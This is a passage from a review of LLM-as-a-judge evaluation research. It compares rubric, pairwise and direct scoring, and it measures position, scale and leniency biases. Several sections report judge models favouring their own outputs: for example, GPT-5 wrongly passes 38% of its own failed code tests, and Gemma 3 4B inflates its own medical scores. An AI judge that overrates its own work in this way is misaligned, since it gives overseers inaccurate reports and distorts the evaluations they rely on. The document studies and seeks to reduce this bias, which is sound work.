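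Swapping the source labels gives more direct evidence that authorship matters. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference score for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's scores barely changed on either dataset. Labels also raised scores in the study of story selections, where judges saw one selection at a time, so a judge told which answer is its own can favour it without comparing it with another.

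Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges could recognize their own unlabeled outputs in single-criterion scoring. They asked nine judges whether they had written each output, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for outputs each judge identified as its own and those it did not. Besides IFEval and HealthBench, they used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where each test a program should pass becomes a yes/no criterion.

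| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge recognises its output | Ratio when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| IFEval | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |
| HealthBench | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. On LiveCodeBench, the judges were too generous to code they recognised as their own and comparatively strict with code they did not. Recognition is therefore linked to self-preference even when there is no competing answer. The link may not be causal. A judge might claim code as its own because it looks correct, and errors in such code could be harder to spot. One way to check is to test whether judges are equally generous to other models' code that they mistake for their own.

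On IFEval, the benchmark where self-preference was larger in pairwise comparison, it made little difference whether judges recognised their own answers. This is some evidence against recognition as the reason for the gap between formats, but it doesn't rule recognition out, since judges might recognise more of their own answers when they also see a competing answer.

### Familiar text

A judge could also favour its own writing without recognising it, simply because the text is familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words),

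$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of one tenth, it is 10.

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own outputs no better than equally familiar outputs from other models. Pombal and colleagues tested this by sorting the outputs into four groups by their perplexity for each judge. In the most familiar group, which had the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable results.

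The LiveCodeBench result is evidence, though not conclusive, that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. Each group covers a range of perplexities, so the judge's own code could still be more familiar than the other code in its group. On IFEval, self-preference disappeared among the most familiar outputs, as the familiarity explanation predicts. Familiarity therefore remains a possible cause on the one benchmark where all three formats have been compared. Like a confident tone, it could also influence the judge more when two answers appear together.

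### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would separate the effect of how many answers a judge sees from the effect of the kind of verdict it gives. The same judge would assess the same pairs in three ways: scoring each answer alone, scoring both answers together, and choosing between them. The scores would be unrounded, probability-weighted averages, and a program would determine the correct verdicts. In some pairs, the judge would have written one of the answers, and in others, two unrelated answers would differ only in tone.

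Some trials would also use a version of the judge's own answer that another model had reworded without changing its content. The researchers would ask the judge which answers it had written, both when it saw them alone and when it saw them in pairs. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of showing both answers on the score bias | Effect of rewording the judge's answer |
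|---|---|---|
| Coarse scores hide the bias | None; the bias looks larger only when the judge has to choose | No change in the difference between seeing one answer and seeing two |
| Comparison gives style more weight | The bias grows for tone as well as for the judge's own answers | The bias still grows if the answers differ in style |
| A rival helps recognition | The bias grows only for the judge's own answers, and the judge identifies them more accurately | The growth disappears |

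Rewording an answer would usually make it less familiar to the judge as well as harder to recognise. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to select reworded answers with about the same perplexity for the judge as the originals. Judges with public weights would be the easiest to test, because researchers can obtain both score probabilities and perplexities directly.

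## How much protection do rubrics give, and where do they fail?

Rubrics give partial protection. A yes/no question about commas or a drug dose is narrow, so a judge's overall preference for an answer has less effect on the verdict. The judge also doesn't have to compare the answer with another or distinguish a 7 from an 8. On IFEval, rubric judges showed less self-preference than pairwise judges, but about as much as judges using direct assessment. IFEval's formatting rules are simple, though, and Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when the same models judged code.

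### When the criteria are unit tests

The criteria on LiveCodeBench are unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check whether the output is correct. Pombal and colleagues used 5,685 tests from 177 problems. Twelve models wrote programs, and the same twelve judged whether each program passed each test. The reference verdicts came from running the tests, so no criterion was a matter of opinion.

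| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Mean rate for unrelated generators | Gap (percentage points) | Self-preference ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 115 of 578 (19.9%) | 3.3% | 16.6 | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) |
| Qwen3 4B | 532 of 1,849 (28.8%) | 13.0% | 15.8 | 2.21 (2.03 to 2.42) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) |
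| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 396 of 1,042 (38.0%) | 22.3% | 15.7 | 1.71 (1.57 to 1.85) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 409 of 2,944 (13.9%) | 9.0% | 4.9 | 1.54 (1.38 to 1.73) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,629 of 2,095 (77.8%) | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 (1.30 to 1.38) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2,300 of 2,905 (79.2%) | 67.8% | 11.4 | 1.17 (1.14 to 1.20) |
| Qwen3 30B | 410 of 1,347 (30.4%) | 28.1% | 2.3 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 926 of 1,772 (52.3%) | 50.9% | 1.4 | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.08) |
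| Gemma 3 12B | 1,172 of 1,962 (59.7%) | 61.5% | −1.8 | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.01) |
| Qwen3 235B | 60 of 953 (6.3%) | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) |

Eight of the twelve judges clearly favoured their own programs. The other four, the two larger Gemma models and the two larger Qwen models, showed no clear self-preference.

GPT-5 is the most accurate judge in the table, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but also the most biased. Its ratio is high partly because it wrongly passes few of the tests that unrelated models fail. Llama 4 Maverick has the second-largest gap but a ratio of only 1.34, because it wrongly passes most failures regardless of which model wrote the program.

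Despite the ratio of 20, GPT-5's leniency toward its own failures adds only about 2 points out of 100 to its score, because it really does pass 94% of the tests. It marked 128 of its 337 failures as passes, and would have marked about 6 if it had judged them as strictly as those of unrelated models. The 2 points are still more than a third of the points it should have lost.

### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to see?

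Pombal and colleagues found that strong models' errors are harder to judge. A weak model's program may crash or ignore half the problem, while GPT-5's may fail only on an unusual input. They measured how hard each program was to judge by the average accuracy of all twelve judges on it. Of GPT-5's failed tests, 65% came from programs on which that average was below 70%, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

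They then recalculated the ratios within bands of similar difficulty:

| Judge | Judges 50–60% accurate | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 2.28 |

If difficulty alone explained the ratios, they would fall to about 1 in every band. GPT-5's ratio stays far above 1 in the bands that contain most of its failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's stays moderately above 1. The result for GPT-oss-120B is weaker than its overall ratio of 5.97 suggests, because its confidence intervals include 1 in the two hardest bands shown.

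A stricter check repeats the earlier HealthBench comparison on code, using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model failed. The ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 209 tests, with an interval from 3.07 to 12.80, and 12.33 against Qwen3 235B on 247 tests. Sonnet and Qwen pass almost the same share of tests, but judges find Sonnet's failures about as hard to spot as GPT-5's, while Qwen's are noticeably easier to spot. Sonnet is therefore the better match, and a ratio of 5 or 6 is probably a fairer estimate of GPT-5's self-preference on code than 20.

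Even this check doesn't make the two programs equally hard to judge, since they can fail the same test for different reasons. Also, if GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when writing its program, it may misunderstand it again when judging and think the program is correct. That would inflate its score as much as favouritism would, and hiding who wrote the program wouldn't prevent it.

GPT-oss-120B's verdicts on GPT-5, a model from the same family, point to the same conclusion. It overrated GPT-5's failures at 9.0 times its rate for unrelated models, and its own failures at 6.0 times that rate. A judge that simply recognised and rewarded its own work should not be more generous to another model's. Blind spots shared within the family, or errors by GPT-5 that are hard to detect, would explain the result better.

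The ratio also varied with program length. Across the twelve judges, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Longer programs give a judge more places to miss an error.

### Medical answers with criteria from physicians

HealthBench uses physician-written criteria, and no program can check whether a chatbot explained a diagnosis clearly, so the reference is the five-model panel described earlier. To show the effect on final scores, Pombal and colleagues subtracted the panel's score for each generator from the judge's score. They then subtracted the judge's average difference across all twelve generators to remove its general leniency.

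| Judge | Shift in its own score (points out of 100) | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | 1.54 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.6 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.5 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.2 | 0.71 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −1.1 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.1 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.1 | 1.03 |

Gemma 3 4B's verdicts badly distort the ranking. The panel scores GPT-5 about 23 points above Gemma 3 4B. Relative to its usual leniency as a judge, Gemma 3 4B raises its own score by 10.9 points and lowers GPT-5's by 12.5, which removes almost all of that gap. It also favors the larger Gemma 3 models, giving 8.5 extra points to the 12B and 5.8 to the 27B.

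GPT-5's bonus is smaller, but people are more likely to use GPT-5 as a judge. Part of the bonus may be deserved, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5 higher than the panel did, by 1.9 points after the same correction for leniency.

Four judges clearly lowered their own scores: the two larger Gemma models, GPT-oss-120B and, by half a point, Qwen3 30B. The ratio gives a different list, headed by the two Llama models. Llama 4 Scout wrongly passes 25% of its own failed criteria and 31% of unrelated models', so its ratio is below 1. But Scout fails more criteria than most of the other models, so it still gives itself 6,330 wrong passes, compared with an average of about 5,500 for each unrelated model, and its score rises. Any lenient judge helps weak generators because they have more failed criteria that it can wrongly pass. Subtracting the judge's average difference does not correct for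 this.

The smaller effects also depend on which models each judge is compared with. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with unrelated models of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 and Gemma 3 4B's rose from 1.16 to 1.35, so both still favoured themselves. But Qwen3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95 and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so it is hard to say whether either is biased.

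A panel that includes the judge's own model family can hide self-preference. This happened with the two OpenAI models, but removing the judge's family changed the other ten ratios by no more than 0.02. The panel can also be wrong, so some of the measured shifts may be its errors. On a set of HealthBench verdicts that physicians had labelled, the large judges tested scored between 0.61 and 0.68, where 1 means full agreement.

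### Which criteria invite bias?

To find out which criteria are most vulnerable, Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 verdicts from 400 HealthBench conversations. It estimates the odds that a judge is too generous on a criterion and how much those odds change when the judge wrote the answer, adjusting for differences in judges' leniency and in the difficulty of the conversations.

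| Property of the criterion | Multiplies the odds of overrating one's own answer by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criterion | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

Suppose a judge is too generous on 10% of criteria of a given type when another model wrote the answer, and has no other self-preference. For its own answers, the rate would be about 19% on emergency referral criteria, with an interval from 12% to 30%. On communication criteria it would be 42%, but the interval is 11% to 81%, so the size of that effect is largely unknown.

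When a criterion is negative, such as "fails to give the user accurate information", a judge that overlooks the fault overrates the answer. In the same example, a negative criterion would raise the rate only from 10% to 10.7%. Rewriting negative criteria as positive ones is unlikely to make much difference.

The finding on communication warrants some caution. HealthBench also labels criteria by the quality they assess, and the "communication quality" label had no detectable effect on self-preference. Longer criteria were no worse than shorter ones. The regression tested thirteen properties, and Pombal and colleagues warn that its intervals are probably a little too narrow. The result for emergency referrals matters mainly because an error there could hurt a patient.

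A more basic problem is that a judge may not apply the criterion at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. For each of 493 HealthBench criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge should have given the two answers opposite verdicts, but it did so in only 37.7% of cases. When the researchers kept the answer but reversed the criterion's meaning, the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one Gemma model and 32.2% for answers by a Llama model.

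Some of these failures may come from the test itself. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the altered answers and criteria, and the researchers' checks may have missed cases where the meaning didn't change. Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, and these did better than chance. Some of that accuracy is expected, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. But the low reversal rates show that a small judge's "yes" can be weak evidence that an answer meets a criterion, though stronger judges may not do as badly.

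### One criterion at a time, or all together?

Judging each criterion in a separate call keeps the verdicts independent, but on IFEval Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with this method than when the judge received the whole list. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for the judge to explain away a failure in its own answer. Many of the prompts had only one criterion, which limited the experiment's power to show a larger difference.

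Other biases may also be reasons to ask a separate question for each criterion. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) studied misleading or overlapping criteria and found that scoring each quality independently can reduce the resulting errors, though this requires more calls to the judge. The order in which a prompt lists its criteria can also have a large effect, which separate questions avoid.

### Order effects in rubrics that describe a scale

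*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) uses "rubric" in its other sense, a list of score descriptions. A judge given such a list is in effect answering a multiple-choice question and may choose an option because of its position in the list.

Good answers earn more 4s and 5s, so counting how often a judge picks the last option in a list ordered from 1 to 5 would not reveal this bias. The researchers had the judge score each text ten times with the options in different orders: the five rotations (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and the same rotations in reverse. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that relied only on the descriptions should choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the texts deserve.

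| Judge | Stories: first place | Stories: last place | News summaries: first place | News summaries: last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-oss-20B leans towards the first option and Gemma 3 27B towards the last, while GPT-oss-120B is close to neutral. Listing the scores in the same order for every judge does not fix this, because the bias differs between judges.

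Changing the number of options doesn't remove the bias either. It was usually weakest with three or five scores and strongest with two or nine. With two options, Gemma 3 27B's average bias was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time. Yes/no criteria might have the same problem, but the experiment used two scores with descriptions and didn't test plain "yes" or "no" answers.

The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a single prompt asked for scores on four or six criteria, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The difference between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 5, depending on the judge and the texts, and reached 0.8 for Qwen3.5 9B on news summaries. The same judge scored stories 0.52 points above average for engagement when engagement came first,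 and 0.25 points below average when it came fourth.

These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once using scores given with the score options in their usual order and once using average scores over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias is not the only cause, because the figure was 21% to 38% even for GPT-oss-120B. Averaging can also let small differences decide between answers that had tied, because the usual order gives only whole-number scores.

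Shuffling the options and averaging the scores helps most with strongly biased judges. It improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.08, and didn't significantly reduce it in any. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Three orders gave 70% of the benefit of ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, so most of the benefit comes from varying the order. Shuffling the order of the criteria improved the correlation in 6 of 12 combinations.

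Instructions were much less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, and writing the descriptions as prose made it about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. The study tested six judges with public weights and none of the latest commercial models.

### The same rubric with different judges

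The most favourable evidence for rubrics comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), which used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered every question, and the same six configurations graded every answer three times. For most questions, the rubric included the official answer as well as criteria with points attached.

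The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, while the answer being graded explained 95.6%. More expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores.

Lin also found no sign that judges favoured their own family. The Luna judges put the Sonnet answers ahead by 1.2% of full marks, while the Sonnet judges put them ahead by only 0.3%. Length alone did not seem to raise scores either, since Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's overall but scored about the same. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, but probably because they covered more of what the question asked for.

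Lin had the judges regrade twelve of the questions with less guidance to see which part of the rubric mattered. The intraclass correlation measures agreement. It is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from differences between answers and 0 when none does.

| What the judge receives | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and point levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer where one exists | 0.888 |
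| Question and answer only | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria alone changed almost nothing. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by an average of 7.4% of full marks and made the judges disagree much more. The exceptions were a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could apparently solve without the official answer.

This may explain why the same kind of format could work so well here and so badly on LiveCodeBench. A judge with an official answer can mostly compare two texts, while a judge deciding whether a program passes a test has to work out what the program does. If the judge also wrote the program, whatever misled it then can mislead it again. No experiment has yet tested this by giving a judge the same criteria with and without an official answer and measuring self-preference each time. Lin reports agreement without the official answer, but not self-preference.

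The study is also small. Because no human marked the answers, it shows that the judges were consistent, not that they were right. The best set of answers earned 93% of full marks, which leaves little room for a judge to overrate it. On essays, the judges gave all six sets of answers nearly the same marks, with or without a rubric, so either the essays were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart.

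### Who writes the criteria?

Everything so far takes the criteria as given. Experts wrote HealthBench's criteria, but hiring experts is expensive, and many evaluators now have a model write them. If the model leaves out a requirement, an answer can break it and still get full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a missing criterion that leaves a factual error unchecked and a vague criterion that lets a wrong answer pass.

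*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by models with criteria written by people on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges were about 27 percentage points less accurate with the model-written criteria, and giving the models more computation did not close the gap. The models handled explicit instructions well but missed requirements that a person would take for granted. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them.

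Medical criteria show a similar gap. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks up medical sources before writing its criteria. Its criteria covered only 50.2% of the requirements in physicians' criteria for 254 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4o, writing its criteria in one step, covered about 41%.

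Criteria written by models can also bring back the biases that rubrics should prevent. According to a review by Chen, Han and colleagues, these criteria tend to focus on surface features such as format and length. If a criterion rewards detail, a judge can apply it perfectly and still favour long answers. The review also cites evidence that one model's criteria are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's, so the choice of which model writes the criteria could affect which answers do well.

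The model that writes the rubric also affects how repeatable the verdicts are. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3 32B, five times each. The verdict changed at least once on 2% of Sonnet's criteria and 9% of Qwen's.

There seems to be no direct test of whether the criteria a model writes favour its own answers. The closest evidence concerns models that write test questions. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that a model that writes the test set can gain enough of an advantage on it to change the ranking, and that the advantage grows when the same model also judges the answers. Criteria could have a similar effect, since a model may list the points it would include in its own answer. Replacing the judge would not remove that bias, because the new judge would still apply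 the same criteria.

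## What are the weaknesses of direct assessment, and when is pairwise comparison more accurate?

A direct-assessment judge usually has to reduce its whole opinion of an answer to one number, whereas a rubric judge answers narrow questions. That number depends partly on things unrelated to the answer, such as where the scale starts and how lenient the judge is. Pairwise comparison avoids these problems, and strong judges often agree with people more closely when they compare ordinary answers than when they score them. But part of the reported advantage comes from how researchers use the scores, and can disappear once they recalibrate them.

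### The case for comparison

People often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to give either one a mark. A judge that sees only one answer has to supply its own standard, while a second answer gives it something to compare against. Comparison also makes small differences easier to see. Two explanations of why the sky is blue might both deserve an 8, but a judge that sees them side by side may notice that one is easier to follow.

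Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, tested this idea on small models. They used SummEval, a benchmark of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each and human ratings of four qualities, such as coherence. The judges either scored each summary from 1 to 10 or compared every pair in both orders, with summaries ranked by their share of wins. FlanT5-3B was the best of the small judges at scoring, but its scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.04 to 0.20, depending on the quality. With comparisons, most judges of at least 3 billion parameters reached correlations of 0.30 to 0.50, about as good as scores from the far larger ChatGPT.

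The test favoured comparison because it used more calls and a crude scoring method. Comparing all 16 summaries of an article in both orders takes 240 calls, while scoring each one once takes 16. The scoring judges returned whole numbers, sampled with some randomness. When Liusie and colleagues used a more detailed prompt and probability-weighted averages instead, Llama 2 13B's correlation for coherence rose from 0.10 to 0.53. Comparison still did better in most settings, but the crude scoring method accounts for a good part of the original gap.

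Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, asked whether a simple correction could rescue the scores. A judge may overuse certain numbers, so they reweighted its probability for each score $s$ on an answer $y$ by how often humans and the judge use that score overall:

$$p_{\text{corrected}}(s\mid y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{judge}}(s\mid y)\cdot\frac{p_{\text{human}}(s)}{p_{\text{judge}}(s)}$$

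Suppose a judge gives an answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, but it gives 4s twice as often as humans do and 3s equally often. Dividing each probability by how often the judge gives that score relative to humans produces weights of 0.3 and 0.4, so 3 becomes the more likely score. On a set of stories, this correction reduced the average distance from the human score from 1.62 points to 1.16. On SummEval, it increased the distance from 0.78 to 0.86.

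Liu, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the judges' standards differed from people's, which reweighting the scores cannot fix. They proposed ranking answers by pairwise comparison instead, using a sorting method that needs far fewer calls than comparing every pair, and reported that it clearly outperformed direct scoring.

However, the small differences that pairwise comparison shows may not be real. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Neither judge's scores showed a significant difference between the two sets of answers. Both judges still picked winners in pairwise comparison, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed when the judge repeated the comparison.

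### Does the best method depend on the judge?

Newer evidence suggests that strong judges benefit more from seeing a competing response. Wang and colleagues tested four judges on RewardBench and on the MT-Bench pairs where the human raters all agreed. They used probability-weighted averages in both formats, which avoids most ties, and ran each judge with and without a short explanation before the verdict. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the better of these two runs.

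| Judge | RewardBench: separate scores | RewardBench: choice between two | MT-Bench: separate scores | MT-Bench: choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 90.5 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2 | 69.7 | 81.6 | 75.4 |

GPT-4o did better when it chose between the answers, while the three small judges did better when they scored each answer separately. This reverses the 2023 result for small models. Finer scores are a likely reason, although the models and tasks also differ. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to use the extra context of seeing both answers together.

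Small judges may struggle partly because they have to choose between the answers. When Mistral 7B saw both MT-Bench answers together but scored each one instead of choosing between them, its accuracy was 80.4%, higher than with either method in the table. On RewardBench, however, scoring the answers separately was still the most accurate method for all three small judges.

If a second answer helps a judge by giving it a standard, a reference answer should help too. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested this with scores from 1 to 5 on five datasets. Adding a reference answer raised the average accuracy of 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%, and that of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. A weak judge can therefore get some of the benefit of a standard without choosing between two answers.

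*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how judging methods interact with judges. It tested every combination of 25 open models and 15 evaluation protocols on four datasets with human verdicts. Every protocol ended in a choice between two answers, so the study does not compare pairwise comparison with direct assessment. It does show that recommending a method after testing it on only one or two judges is risky.

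Jeong and colleagues developed the protocol that scored best on average, in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them. It scored 67.9%, compared with 66.2% for simply asking which answer was better. But when Liu, Shi and colleagues paired each protocol with the judge that suited it best, it ranked seventh. It helped the ten weakest judges most. The ten strongest did better with a protocol in which they first wrote their own evaluation criteria and a reference answer.

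The protocol barely affected how the judges ranked. Their accuracy under the simplest protocol correlated at 0.98 with their average accuracy over all 15 protocols. Average accuracy ranged from 50% to 84% across judges but only from 61% to 68% across protocols, so switching to a better judge usually helped more than switching protocols.

### Scores depend on the numbers offered

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a judge can rank the same texts better on one scale than another, even when both have the same number of steps, as 1 to 5 and 3 to 7 do. He had Llama and Qwen models score SummEval's summaries for coherence on four five-step scales and measured the correlation with human ratings. On the scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models mostly answered 4, while the smaller Qwen models leaned towards 2.

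His remedy, contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family. The small model has similar favourite numbers but is much worse at judging quality, so subtracting its preferences removes mostly the bias. The judge picks the score with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{large}}(s)-\lambda\log p_{\text{small}}(s)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much to subtract. Suppose the large model gives 2 a probability of 0.5 and 3 a probability of 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.6 and 0.2. With $\lambda=0.5$, the values are −0.44 for 2 and −0.11 for 3, so the judge's score changes from 2 to 3.

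| Scale offered | Qwen2.5 14B alone | With the 3B model's preferences subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 |

The average correlation rises from 0.392 to 0.438, but nearly all of the gain comes from the two unusual scales, so an evaluator who already uses 1 to 5 with this judge would gain almost nothing. When Fujinuma subtracted the preferences of a larger helper, the 7B model, the correlation on the 1-to-5 scale fell to 0.282 because that helper often favoured the correct score. Llama 3.1 8B did best on 3 to 7, so the usual scale was not best for every judge. All the judges were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

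Judges are also sensitive to whether high numbers mean good or bad. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. They kept the description of each quality level but reversed the numbers, so that "excellent" was 1 instead of 5, then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would give every answer the same converted score as before.

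Judges also change some scores when they simply repeat the task. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal scale twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline. These are the results for six of the judges on SummEval:

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
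| GPT-oss-120B | 78% | 71% | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma 4 31B almost never changes a score on repetition, so most of its disagreement after the scale is reversed comes from the scale's direction. Without the repetition baseline, it would look as robust as GPT-5.4, because their agreement after the reversal was 81% and 82%, respectively. Across all judges and benchmarks, agreement dropped in 34 of 35 cases, and in 25 the drop was clearly larger than the 2 points the researchers allowed for noise.

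The direction can also change a leaderboard. On BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with its own scale descriptions for each task, the top-ranked system changed for two of the seven judges. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, averaging the scores from both directions brought them closer to those ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though usually only slightly. Averaging any two runs also breaks ties, so some of this gain may come from that rather than from the reversal.

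Six of the seven judges were least affected when they scored summaries for consistency with the source article, which they could check against the text, and most affected when they scored coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the numbers when they have to invent their own standard. This explanation fits the argument for comparison, but the pattern has exceptions, and they did not test the explanation by rewriting the criteria.

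A pairwise judge that answers only "A" or "B" cannot misinterpret a numeric scale, but it can still be biased toward one label, as Claude-v1 was toward "Assistant A".

### Bunched scores and lenient judges

Judges often give most answers the same one or two scores. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. On a scale from 1 to 10, it scored 97% of them between 6 and 8. It gave 87 papers its highest score, so nobody could have used the scores to choose the best 20. The scores were still informative, because 61% of those 87 papers met the reviewers' standard for acceptance, compared with 40% of all the papers.

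A longer scale may not prevent ties. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score RewardBench answers from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. With a scale from 1 to 99, ties rose to 20%. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fell from 35% to 24%. On the pairs that tied on the shorter scale, the judges' probability-weighted average scores identified the better answer about 70% of the time. The judges' score distributions contained information about which answer was better, but rounding removed it, as in the earlier example of a judge with a 0.2-point bias.

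Judges also differ in leniency. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored the 232 papers 2.1 points higher on average than the human reviewers did, Llama 3.3 70B 3.4 points higher, and GPT-oss-120B 1.0 point higher. Leniency can also change between versions of a model. Across more than 100,000 essay scores, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that leniency shifted significantly in all five comparisons between model versions, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

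Educational testing has a standard way to separate a judge's severity from the quality of a text. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

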